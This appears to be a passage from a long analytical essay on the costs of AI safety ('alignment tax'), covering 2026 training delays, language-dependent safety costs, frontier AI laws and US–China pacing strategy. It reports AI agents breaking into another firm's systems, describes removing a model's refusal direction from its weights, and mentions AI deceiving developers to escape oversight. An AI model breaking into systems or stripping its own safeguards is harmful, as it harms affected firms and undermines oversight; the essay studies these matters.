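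On 30 November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing a law that would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, with an exemption for safety research. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, the wait would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Lifland estimates that the proposed legal wait would delay them by about two months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively.

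On the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, but gave no number or date.

### Were they willing to pay, or did they have other reasons?

The companies may have accepted these delays because they thought the added safety was worth the wait. The strongest evidence is what they did before or without a public scandal: Anthropic discarded training, Mythos was long delayed, and OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Most of this evidence comes from the companies' own accounts, but it's hard to see what Anthropic would have gained by quietly throwing away three days of work in February, other than a better-behaved model.

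Small sacrifices for safety are also consistent with the race models. By Gan's figures, if the overall risk of catastrophe is low, each of three racing labs would accept a two-week delay that lowered it by roughly 4 percentage points. A company whose agents had just attacked another firm might well believe that two weeks of repairs would lower the risk that much, and so accept the delay even if it gave no weight to the harm to everyone else.

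A less flattering reading is that developers make sacrifices for safety only after public harm. OpenAI's summer pause and the new monitoring that followed fit this well. Anthropic also admits that its security work in the spring missed evaluations run by outside partners, where the July incidents turned out to have happened. But this reading doesn't explain the earlier delays. It is harder to dismiss a weaker version, that companies do some safety work all along but accept large interruptions only after a scare. Amodei calls the November delay proactive, and it may have been, but by then regulators, journalists and his own employees had spent four months thinking about AI agents breaking into systems.

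On the most cynical reading, slowing down is a strategy for whoever is ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. When it announced the six-week delay, it had just released Claude Fable 5.2, which was roughly five months ahead of Epoch's trend line, so it was in a good position to wait. New rules would also burden smaller developers more than large ones.

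*Same Song, New Ticker* adds that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or can check the new one, that Anthropic's products kept coming out on schedule, and that the essay appeared 11 days after the company's shares began trading. The shares rose about 7% that morning, although index funds had to buy them that day. The post also describes a draft bill that Anthropic was promoting to Congress in October. Under the bill, only the Commerce Department could ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. That is much narrower than what Amodei publicly asked for six weeks later.

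The delay was probably real. Anthropic had already told investors in its October prospectus that it had put off pretraining for more than a month, and a false statement there carries legal risk. It listed the delay among the risks to its business, an unlikely place for a marketing claim. A company can also be sincere about safety and still find it much easier to act on when it's ahead, and Anthropic's policy on pausing includes being ahead as a condition.

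My best guess is that the companies will give up something for safety, that incidents make them willing to give up more, and that a comfortable lead over competitors makes this easier.

 None of the training pauses was long enough to test whether a developer would give up its lead.

A pause by a company that was behind would be much better evidence that developers will accept losses for safety, particularly if its rivals kept going. So would a long delay after a failed internal test, if the company had published the threshold in advance and no incident was in the news. If companies delay releases only after public harm, their delays should become rarer and shorter with time after the summer of 2026. If they delay only while they are ahead, Anthropic should drop its 14-day wait soon after a competitor overtakes it.

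Embedded evaluators could settle some factual questions by recording the planned start date of each training run before any delay and logging which research jobs used a new model during its waiting period. Comparing the bills companies support in private with the ones they describe in public would also help.

Anthropic has said it will extend its pretraining delay if it isn't satisfied with its security by January. It now has public shareholders, and Mills (2026) reports in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* that companies going public face pressure to keep offering better models to justify their valuations. If Anthropic extended the delay while OpenAI released a stronger model, it would be making a sacrifice for safety that none of the 2026 training pauses clearly required.

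## Who bears the tax, and who can avoid it?

A developer pays for alignment first, because it hires the researchers and rents the computing power. It may then recover part of the cost by charging customers more. Whatever it can't recover reduces its investors' returns.

In a competitive market, customers bear roughly this share of an added cost:

$$\frac{\varepsilon_S}{\varepsilon_S + \varepsilon_D}$$

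Here $\varepsilon_D$ is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%, and $\varepsilon_S$ is the percentage by which the amount sellers offer rises for the same price increase. Suppose safeguards add \$1 to the cost of a job and $\varepsilon_S$ is 2. If every developer has to add them, customers must either pay more or go without, so $\varepsilon_D$ might be 1 and the price rises by 67 cents. If only one developer adds them, its customers can switch to a rival. For that developer $\varepsilon_D$ might be 18, so it can raise its price by only 10 cents, and its investors lose the other 90 cents.

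In 2026 a developer acting alone would probably be close to the second case. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* cites Morningstar data showing that the price of AI text processing had fallen 97% since the end of 2024. The Chinese company Moonshot was selling Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin was 11% in the third quarter, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. If Anthropic couldn't raise prices, an extra expense equal to 1% of revenue would have cut its operating profit by about 9%.

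Investors also lose when a model comes out late. In the latest quarter that Yeni Şafak covers, Anthropic earned more than 80% of its revenue from models less than six months old. The company warned in its October prospectus that its models might improve more slowly than those of rivals without similar safety measures.

Even if prices don't rise, customers can lose by waiting longer for a model or getting worse answers from it. In Gan's model, the regulator can deliberately divert computing from serving customers to safety.

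When a developer doesn't pay the tax, people who never bought anything from it may lose. Hugging Face had to deal with the July break-in, although OpenAI had run the test that caused it. Lawsuits can shift some of such costs back to the developer, and CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic told investors it could face suits over harm caused by its models. But shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth. If a company worth $1 trillion caused $10 trillion of damage, victims, insurers and governments would bear at least $9 trillion of it.

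A careful developer can't protect outsiders from its rivals. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic warned that the rest of the industry might not adopt similar safety measures, which would leave risks that its own approach couldn't fully reduce.

### Do speakers of some languages pay more?

Customers who pay the same price can lose different amounts of performance to safety training. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) tested whether the loss depends on the language a person writes in. They compared four open models, with 27 to 72 billion parameters, with versions of the same models that no longer refused most requests.

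To make such a version, a programmer finds the direction $v$ in the model's internal representation that is most closely linked to refusing, and removes it from the model's weights $W$:

$$W' = W - v v^\top W$$

Yoon and colleagues used this version as the unaligned reference, so that a model's general weakness in Thai, for example, would affect both sides of the comparison. They translated 300 harmless prompts that look dangerous from English into Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. GPT-5-mini judged which version's answer was more helpful. The "Safety Cost" for a language is the unaligned version's win rate in that language.

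| Model | Unaligned version's win rate in English | Average in the other five languages | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 17.5% | 36.8% | +19.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 28.4% | 39.3% | +10.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50.1% | 50.7% | +0.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 57.4% | 47.1% | −10.3 |

Yoon and colleagues conclude that non-English users "consistently" bear a higher cost. Their results show this clearly for two models, but Llama has almost no gap and Qwen3 has a large one in the opposite direction.

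They explain the Qwen3 result by saying that its safety training often fails to take effect outside English. As evidence, they trained two versions of a smaller Qwen3 model that differed only in 20,000 examples, which were English safety data for one and ordinary instructions for the other. The version without the safety data won 57.9% of comparisons in English and an average of 41.6% in four other languages. But the released Qwen3-32B was almost as safe in other languages as in English. Its rate of unsafe answers was 72 percentage points lower in English than that of the version that had lost its refusals, and 65 to 72 points lower in the other languages. Only Korean was far below English.

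The gaps for Gemma and Qwen2.5 also have more than one cause. When Yoon and colleagues compared only answers of similar length, Gemma's gap fell to 13.3 points and Qwen2.5's to 8.0. On ordinary prompts that shouldn't trigger caution, Qwen2.5's gap disappeared, but Gemma still had a gap of 6.2 points. So something other than safety training probably accounts for about a third of Gemma's gap.

Refusals explained most of the difference on the hardest set of prompts, but little on the other two. When both versions answered, the judge mostly preferred one because it gave more practical detail or covered more of the subject. A developer that counted only refusals in each language would miss this difference in the answers. The automated judge seems reliable enough to detect it, since native speakers of English, Korean and Chinese agreed with its choice 88–93% of the time when neither called a tie.

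These figures are more useful for comparing languages than for measuring the total alignment tax, because the unaligned version of Gemma is a weak baseline. The safety-trained version had a win rate of 82.5% in English and about 63% in the other languages, so on average the judge found it *more* helpful than the unaligned version in all of them. One likely reason is that removing refusals damaged the model. Gemma's average score on five general tests fell from 66.0 to 62.2.

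### Why fixed costs fall hardest on small firms

The burden on a developer depends heavily on its revenue, because writing a safety policy and preparing for an audit take about as much work for a company with a thousand customers as for one with a million. If compliance costs $5 million a year, that is 10% of revenue for a firm with $50 million in annual revenue. Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. At that pace, $5 million would be about 0.015% of its annual revenue.

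Safeguards that use computing power on every request burden small and large firms more equally, because their cost grows with sales. If monitoring costs 5% of revenue on top of the $5 million, the small firm pays 15% of its revenue in total and the large one just over 5%.

A small firm can avoid much of the fixed part of the alignment tax by building its product on a model that a large developer has already aligned. But the firm then depends on a developer that may also compete with it.

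### How laws shift the burden

Illinois dealt with this problem by excusing smaller companies from the most expensive duties in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. As National Law Review's *Client Alert- Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* explains, the law covers companies that train a model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. If such a company and its affiliates together earn more than \$500 million a year, it must publish a safety framework from January 2028 and have independent auditors check every year whether it complies.

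According to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*, smaller frontier developers must still publish a report when they release a new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Those include a model deceiving its developer to escape oversight, if the deception happens outside a controlled test and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

With the revenue threshold at $500 million, $5 million of extra compliance work would be at most about 1% of a covered firm's revenue. The threshold creates a jump, since a firm that grew from $499 million to $501 million would take on $5 million in costs for $2 million in extra sales. But few AI companies are likely to stay small to avoid it. Even after its growth slowed, Anthropic's revenue rose by 45% in a single quarter.

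A larger weakness is that a company's revenue is a poor guide to how dangerous its models are. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but no revenue could train an extremely capable model and still have only the lighter duties.

California and New York passed similar laws in late 2025. The EU's AI Act has no revenue threshold. Every provider of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of the training data and, with some exceptions for free and open models, document the model. If a model took more than $10^{25}$ operations to train, the Act presumes that it poses a systemic risk. The provider must then test the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents.

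| Law | Who has the strictest duties | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers above $10^{26}$ operations and \$500 million in revenue | An independent audit every year from 2028 |
| California SB 53 | Developers above $10^{26}$ operations and \$500 million in revenue | No compulsory audit |
| New York RAISE Act | Developers above $10^{26}$ operations and \$500 million in revenue | Reports disagree |
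| EU AI Act | Providers of models above $10^{25}$ operations | The European Commission can evaluate models itself |

WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) says New York requires a single audit, when a developer first becomes large enough. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* instead calls the Illinois audit requirement the first of any kind. Mondaq also cites a forecast that about 30 models will exceed $10^{26}$ operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. As more models pass that level, the revenue threshold will increasingly determine which developers have to pay for audits.

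OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois law, though TechNet, an industry group, objected that audits would require private parties to make "highly subjective determinations". The law exempts smaller companies from the audits, so the two companies probably didn't support it to burden small rivals. They may have supported it because complying is cheap. Auditors check whether a developer follows its own framework, so a developer that promised little would have little to do. The duties described in legal summaries also don't include a maximum level of risk or a requirement to delay a model, which are the parts of the alignment tax that could cost billions.

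Business customers will do some of the work. According to National Law Review, they will change their contracts with AI suppliers and their plans for handling incidents.

### Who can avoid paying?

A developer that sells to the public can't easily escape the American state laws by moving. According to Mondaq, the laws apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the US AI market, WTOP News reports. If a company with $1 billion in American sales withdrew from those states to save $5 million, it would give up about $400 million in sales.

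A foreign company with no American sales or offices has much less to lose. It might break the law if people in Chicago downloaded its model, but Illinois would have trouble collecting a fine. On a larger scale, critics of a slowdown worry that Chinese developers could overtake American ones that slowed down. Amodei has written that an agreement with China would need either "ironclad verifiability" or limits modest enough that cheating wouldn't be a mortal military threat. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes a complaint in *China Daily* that compares Amodei's plan to a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced".

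Users can also avoid the tax with open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The publisher may pay for safety training that users then undo. In tests by Yoon and colleagues, removing refusals raised Qwen2.5's unsafe answers to harmful English prompts from 7% to 66%, while its average score on the five general tests fell only from 69.5 to 68.6. Llama's unsafe answers rose less, from 8% to 30%.

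The law may not apply to someone who removes a model's refusals. European Commission guidelines generally treat a person who modifies a model as its new provider only if the modification took more than a third of the original training computation, and removing refusals takes almost none. Customers who want fewer restrictions also don't have to accept a very old model. Yeni Şafak cites Epoch AI's estimate that open models are only about four months behind closed ones. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, open models handled more than half of text traffic in August 2026, up from 13% in April.

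Late entrants can use a safety method without paying to discover it. Yoon and colleagues did this on a small scale when they trained their own Qwen3 model on eight processors, using safety data from the published recipe for OLMo 3, an open model. If a method costs $50 million to discover and $2 million to copy, a follower gets the same protection for 4% of the price. Copying is good for safety once the method exists, but it gives each developer a reason to let someone else pay for the research. A company could prevent copying by keeping its methods secret, but its rivals' models would then be less safe.

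### Would a common slowdown protect the leaders?

If every company had to slow down together, none could gain by refusing, but smaller firms object that they could not catch up either. In WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, David Bellamy of the Institute of Foundation Models, which develops open-source AI with backing from the United Arab Emirates, estimates that the institute's model is about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. He argues that in a freeze, whoever has the strongest model would dominate the market. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, says that a "privately coordinated slowdown" would lock in the advantage of the few companies that already have the most computing, money and customers.

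The objection is plausible. Yeni Şafak reports that none of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google has kept the lead for long, because companies keep releasing better models. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, warns that firms shut out of such a market may have to sell themselves to a leader or close.

How much a follower loses depends on the rule, though. At the recent pace of 14 points a year on Epoch's index, a follower six months behind trails by 7 points. That gap stays the same if everyone stops or if everyone moves at half speed, but at half speed the follower needs a year instead of six months to reach the leader's present level. If a rule limits only the most capable models to half speed, the follower catches up with the leader in a year. Amodei's plan isn't a freeze, so it could help or hurt smaller firms, depending on where the limit begins.

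Some customers object too. On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini filed a proposed class action in California against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development and so reduced the value of paid subscriptions (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). In effect, they accuse the companies of agreeing to make customers bear a delay tax.

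Their main evidence is that on 12 September, the day Amodei called for pacing, Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all publicly agreed with him. They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several labs described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. To win, they must show that the companies made an agreement. The companies could answer that each decided independently, or that they were asking for government action, which US antitrust law generally allows.

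Safety alone may not be a strong defence against an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that competing on price would lead to dangerous buildings, and the Supreme Court rejected that as a justification for restricting competition. Amodei had anticipated the problem and suggested that the government permit certain safety discussions between companies. Altman replied that the companies didn't need to wait for an exemption before starting work.

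The case is still at an early stage. *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (Koenig, 2026) reports that SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other defendants and move its part to arbitration. In November a judge refused to separate it, according to *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026).

The plaintiffs don't object to a company deciding by itself to slow down, but a company loses most by slowing down alone, because its rivals keep going. thezvi takes Anthropic's prospectus to mean that, apart from admitting outside evaluators, the company will pace its work only if the whole industry does. A common rule removes the penalty for caution, and a law could impose such a rule without any agreement between rivals. It would also let developers pass more of the cost on to customers, so the subscribers might pay more under a law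 than if each company had acted alone.

Under a common rule, smaller firms would still start behind their larger rivals. Lawmakers could help them by basing limits on what a model can do and by paying small developers' audit fees. But if the rule exempted small firms, a developer six months behind could reach today's frontier in six months without the safeguards its larger rivals had to pay for.

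## How does strategy differ between low-tax and high-tax worlds?

How much a rival six months behind matters depends on how long the leader needs for alignment. Suppose a developer is four months ahead of its nearest rival, and the quickest safe design would delay its next system by one month, six months or 24 months. If $L$ is the lead, $D$ the delay and $v$ the speed at which rivals work during the delay, as a fraction of their normal speed, the developer finishes with a lead of

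$$L - vD$$

| Delay | Position if rivals keep going | Fastest the nearest rival can go without overtaking | Who has to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 3 months ahead | Full speed | Nobody |
| 6 months | 2 months behind | 67% of normal | Rivals less than six months behind |
| 24 months | 20 months behind | 17% of normal | Anyone who could reach the frontier within two years |

A developer can use part of its lead to cover a one-month delay without anyone's permission. For a six-month delay, it needs an agreement, but perhaps with only two or three companies, which would have to slow down by a third or wait as well. For a 24-month delay, everyone near the frontier would have to nearly halt, working at a sixth of normal speed for two years. Any company that cheated could take the lead, so governments would have to inspect data centres and punish violations.

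### How large are the leads?

A four-month lead is realistic for the top company at a good moment. Amodei described Anthropic's lead with Mythos as several months, and no company has kept the lead for long.

Chinese developers are somewhat further behind. Epoch AI finds that their models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives six and a half months. For open-weight models, NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports a UK AI Security Institute estimate of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports a Mozilla estimate of four months.

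Stanford's AI Index goes further and says the gap between American and Chinese models has "effectively closed", according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. In March 2026 the best American model led by 2.7%. The gap could still be several months, because a small difference in score can take months to close.

Most of these estimates compare public release dates. American companies sometimes keep their best models private for months, while Chinese ones tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the American lead for this reason.

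These differences matter most in the six-month case. An agreement among American companies would be enough, with one month to spare, if Chinese developers are seven months behind, but it would have to include them if they are four months behind.

### The contest determines which cost matters

A delay can be fatal or trivial, depending on the contest. Kokotajlo illustrated this in 2020 with three scenarios, which he did not claim were the most likely.

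In a sudden takeoff, one project's AI improves so fast that its owner gains control of the future, so the outcome depends almost entirely on who finishes first. A developer with a four-month lead loses if its safe design takes six months longer to build. If the design is ready on time but costs twice as much to run, the developer can probably still win.

In a gradual economic takeover, billions of AI agents come to dominate the economy over several decades, and no single person or AI holds most of the power. Designs become popular by being cheap and capable, and the most popular ones shape the future. Aligned agents might then easily make up even a 24-month delay, but a small permanent cost compounds. Suppose aligned and unaligned agents start with equal resources and reinvest what they earn. If unaligned agents' resources grow by 30% a year and aligned agents' by 28%, the aligned share falls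 from 50% to 42% after 20 years.

In the last scenario, a few powerful factions struggle for nearly a decade, mainly through propaganda, alliances and betrayal. A poorer faction with better strategy can beat a richer one, so each wants the most capable AI advisers and cares much less about their price. An alignment method that made advisers slightly worse at planning could be more damaging here than one that made them three times as expensive.

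Kokotajlo therefore judged alignment methods by the kind of competition they would face. He thought that training state-of-the-art AI to have human values would be slow to get right, but would then add little cost and lose little performance. That suits a gradual takeover better than a sudden one. He suggested that the best hope might be a race of moderate speed, because a very fast one leaves nobody time to align anything, and a very slow one gives competitors time to find and exploit every advantage of ignoring human values.

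### When the tax is low

If the tax is low, technical research and ordinary regulation may be enough. Christiano's programme aims to bring this about by making aligned systems competitive, so that even a selfish developer has little reason not to use them.

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that current safety proposals are already in this range. It estimates that America's tenfold advantage in computing power is worth one to two years of progress, and that concrete safety demands would cost perhaps 1–2%. If equal percentage cuts in computing power always cause equal delays, losing 2% would set the US back by three to six days.

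The calculation covers the demands people are making now. It is little help in estimating what it would take to align a system that does most AI research by itself, and Cotton-Barratt expects the tax to rise towards its peak with such systems.

### Why a careful project might need more than a year

*Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead* attributes a much more demanding view to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They expect the first AGI developers to keep finding problems that force them to stop and redesign or retrain large parts of the system. They think a careful group would therefore need a lead of more than a year, including unpublished ideas, and enough secrecy to protect both.

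The post imagines a company that could have its AI improving itself within a year if it ignored the consequences. The company wants an alarm for certain kinds of thought, but the AI's thoughts are too opaque to classify, or the monitors slow the system down intolerably. When the company tries to stop the AI from thinking about deceiving people, the AI can no longer ask its programmers useful questions. Parts of the system that were balanced at one level of capability become unbalanced at the next. Several of these repairs take "many months", and three four-month repairs done in sequence would take a year.

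The list dates from 2017 and describes invented problems, so it can't show how many problems a real team would face. Its author also warns that it isn't representative, and that the real difficulty comes earlier. A team might see that its AI wants to kill everyone and have no idea how to change that. Extra months would help only if the team learned something in that time.

By this standard, a developer with a four-month lead has already failed unless it can extend that lead. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, aims to lengthen America's lead over China, partly to buy time for managing risk. But a longer national lead gives no extra time to a careful American company whose closest rival is also American.

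### When developers need an agreement

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to help build the means to pace automated AI research through international coordination. The AI Futures Project had already published an ambitious international plan called Plan A. In August it added proposals for the US alone in *How to pace the US frontier*, which uses "pacing" to mean controlling when AI above a given capability level is developed in a country. Amodei's proposals in the autumn began with democratic countries and then moved to a wider agreement.

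On 8 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause. The Center for American Progress quotes him: "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." His objection is strongest against a long delay that only the US observes. It is weaker against a six-month delay if the American lead is seven months, and it assumes that China would refuse any agreement.

Anthropic argues that engagement with China on safety is most likely to succeed if the US defends its advantage in computing, and Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race* predicts that China will cooperate more readily if American capabilities are comfortably ahead. Anthropic has a commercial interest in restricting Chinese rivals. The argument could fail because the US has less need of a deal if it feels comfortably ahead, and China, if it is far behind, may suspect that the deal is meant to keep it there.

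The US and China will each want to check on the other, whatever leads them to cooperate. The Institute for Progress (IFP), where Fist and Khan work, recommends that the US use its AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and prepare methods of verification.

### When the tax is too high for a bargain

Yudkowsky has called for an international shutdown of frontier AI training. Supporters of a halt want governments to first build the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict dangerous AI work across borders, which some supporters call an off switch. Governments would then use it together.

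Supporters of a halt can accept an alignment tax of any size, since nobody is racing, and they don't need to know whether a working method is two years away or 20. But a halt needs the broadest agreement of any strategy and delays the benefits of AI for everyone. If the tax turned out to be one month, nearly all of that sacrifice would have been unnecessary. Enforcement would also get harder as cheaper chips and better algorithms allowed smaller groups to train dangerous systems.

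### Can the US afford to pace the frontier?

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Forethought, October 2026), Parrack argues that the US could slow AI development without waiting for China. He assumes that pacing is good for safety and considers only whether it would endanger American security. Under his version of pacing, labs might have to cap the computing power they use for research, but they would keep selling and using AI.

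In his view, America's real advantage is having about nine times as much AI computing as China, a lead of several years, whereas its lead in research is only a few months. He estimates that a leading US lab has about 3.5 times the computing of a Chinese counterpart. Because research can't be split perfectly into parallel tasks, this makes it only about 1.9 times as fast when the two are equally capable. The figures fit a rule in which research speed grows with the square root of computing:

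$$\sqrt{3.5} \approx 1.9$$

By the same rule, a US lab that used only twice its rival's computing for research would still be about 1.4 times as fast. It could put the other 43% of its computing into safety and security and gain almost five months on its rival each year.

Parrack also argues that a nine-to-one computing advantage would let the US use about nine times as many AI workers as China even if their models were equally good. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) made a similar case with a tenfold advantage. Parrack adds that if China put half its computing into research and US labs matched that amount, the US would have 17 times as much left for other uses. This is right if US labs collectively match China's research computing. If the US starts with 9 units and China with 1, that leaves 8.5 units against 0.5. If three US labs each matched it separately, the ratio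 would be 15.

He suggests that pacing might not even slow the US down, since OpenAI has already lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. Pacing would also give labs time to protect their models from theft. Without that protection, China could steal the models and erase the US lead overnight.

Parrack and his opponents disagree partly about what kind of contest the US is in. 80,000 Hours reports that David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, has said "every month counts" because the US is only six to nine months ahead. That would be true in a sudden takeoff, but Parrack's nine-fold workforce is most valuable in a long contest where both sides have similar models and the side that can run more of them wins.

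### Objections to the compute argument

Parrack himself lists three objections. China might pool its computing power when the US can't, export controls might fail while the US is moving slowly, or the US might misjudge its lead and let China pull ahead.

Pooling could remove most of the speed advantage. If the leading Chinese lab has a third of the computing that Chinese labs use for frontier research and the government gives it the rest, the American lab's computing advantage falls from 3.5-fold to about 1.2-fold, and its research would be only about 8% faster. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that national totals matter less than whether China can concentrate enough computing in one lab. It judged that China had enough chips to match the largest American training runs of the time, which used about 100,000, and might keep pace up to 500,000. But it projected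 that a single frontier model would need millions of chips by 2030, which would make pooling much harder.

Export controls determine how long the American advantage in AI chips lasts. In ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*, the median estimate for October 2026 is the equivalent of over 30 million Nvidia H100 AI chips in the US and about one million in China, plus almost another million that Chinese companies can rent abroad. Jordan Schneider, the host, concludes that the American advantage is ten to one even in the worst case. But according to the episode's summary, if China keeps importing advanced chipmaking machines at the recent rate, it could approach parity in making AI chips within a decade.

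In November the US began requiring licences for chips supplied to foreign data centres that rent substantial computing to Chinese companies. Rented chips provide about a fifth of China's AI computing, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, but it is uncertain whether the Commerce Department will enforce the rule.

The danger of accidentally losing the lead depends on how much of China's progress comes from copying. If American labs did research 1.9 times as fast as Chinese labs and nobody copied them, the gap should grow by almost 11 months a year, but it has stayed at around seven months. Epoch AI argues that labs with little computing power are unlikely to innovate faster than labs with more, but may be able to replicate what those labs discover. Chinese companies also train on the outputs of American models (distillation) and buy training data more cheaply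 once it is a few months old.

This helps the case for pacing, because a slower leader gives its followers less to copy. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *“How many months are Chinese models behind” is the wrong question for pacing*, argue that the relevant question is how large the gap would be if the US slowed down. ChinaTalk's December analysis tries to answer that, citing an Institute for Progress estimate that the top American labs' 16-fold computing advantage should be worth about 13 months, and that distillation closes about half of that gap. Sixteen-fold is four doublings, so by this estimate each doubling is worth a little over three months. If American labs gave up half their computing, the 13 months would fall to just under ten. After distillation, the gap would be about three to five months instead of six and a half.

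ChinaTalk likewise concludes that limits on computing would erase a chunk of the US lead but probably not all of it. It is more optimistic about waiting longer to release finished models to the public, since Chinese labs would have fewer new models to learn from. But delaying release isn't pacing, because the companies' private models would keep improving.

Blocking distillation would protect the lead more directly. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%. ChinaTalk doubts this will be enough, particularly in programming, where a customer can still see what the model does even if its reasoning is hidden. Chinese labs can train on those actions and run tests to check that the code works.

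So Parrack's argument is fairly strong for an alignment tax that consists mainly of computing or a delay of a few months, but it doesn't hold for a 24-month delay. If American labs stopped frontier research for two years and China continued at its present pace, a seven-month lead would become a 17-month deficit. Even if China then stopped copying, American labs with a 1.9-fold advantage would need about 19 months to catch up. They might catch up sooner by copying Chinese labs, but China would have the more capable AI in the meantime.

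The argument also concerns countries. An American company that slows down alone still loses to American rivals with equal computing power. A developer with a four-month lead benefits from America's compute advantage mainly because it makes a rule covering all American companies less dangerous to adopt.

### Acting before anyone knows the tax

Suppose the developer thinks alignment has a 50% chance of taking one extra month, a 30% chance of taking six and a 20% chance of taking 24. Relying on its lead would have only a 50% chance of working. But if everyone halted for two years, there would be an 80% chance that at least 18 months of the delay were unnecessary.

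If governments need 18 months to negotiate a treaty and set up inspections, they have to start well before they know whether the alignment tax is high enough to make the treaty necessary. If the tax turns out to be low, they have wasted some money and diplomatic effort. If it is high and they haven't prepared, a developer has to choose between releasing an unsafe system and letting a rival do so.

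Fist and colleagues take roughly this approach. They aren't certain that pacing would do more good than harm, so they favour steps that cost little or have other benefits even if AI never automates its own research. Governments would set thresholds in advance for when automated research becomes dangerous. A company that crossed one would have an incentive to move resources from its riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI.

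The threshold is the weak point, because a model might pass the chosen tests without being aligned, and companies would press for a threshold they were unlikely to reach. A failed test is more informative than a pass, so the developer should run its tests while it still has time to respond. If it spends one month on alignment and the model still fails, it has three months of lead left to persuade its rivals to slow down. If it finds out in the fifth month, a rival has already overtaken it and has much less reason to agree.
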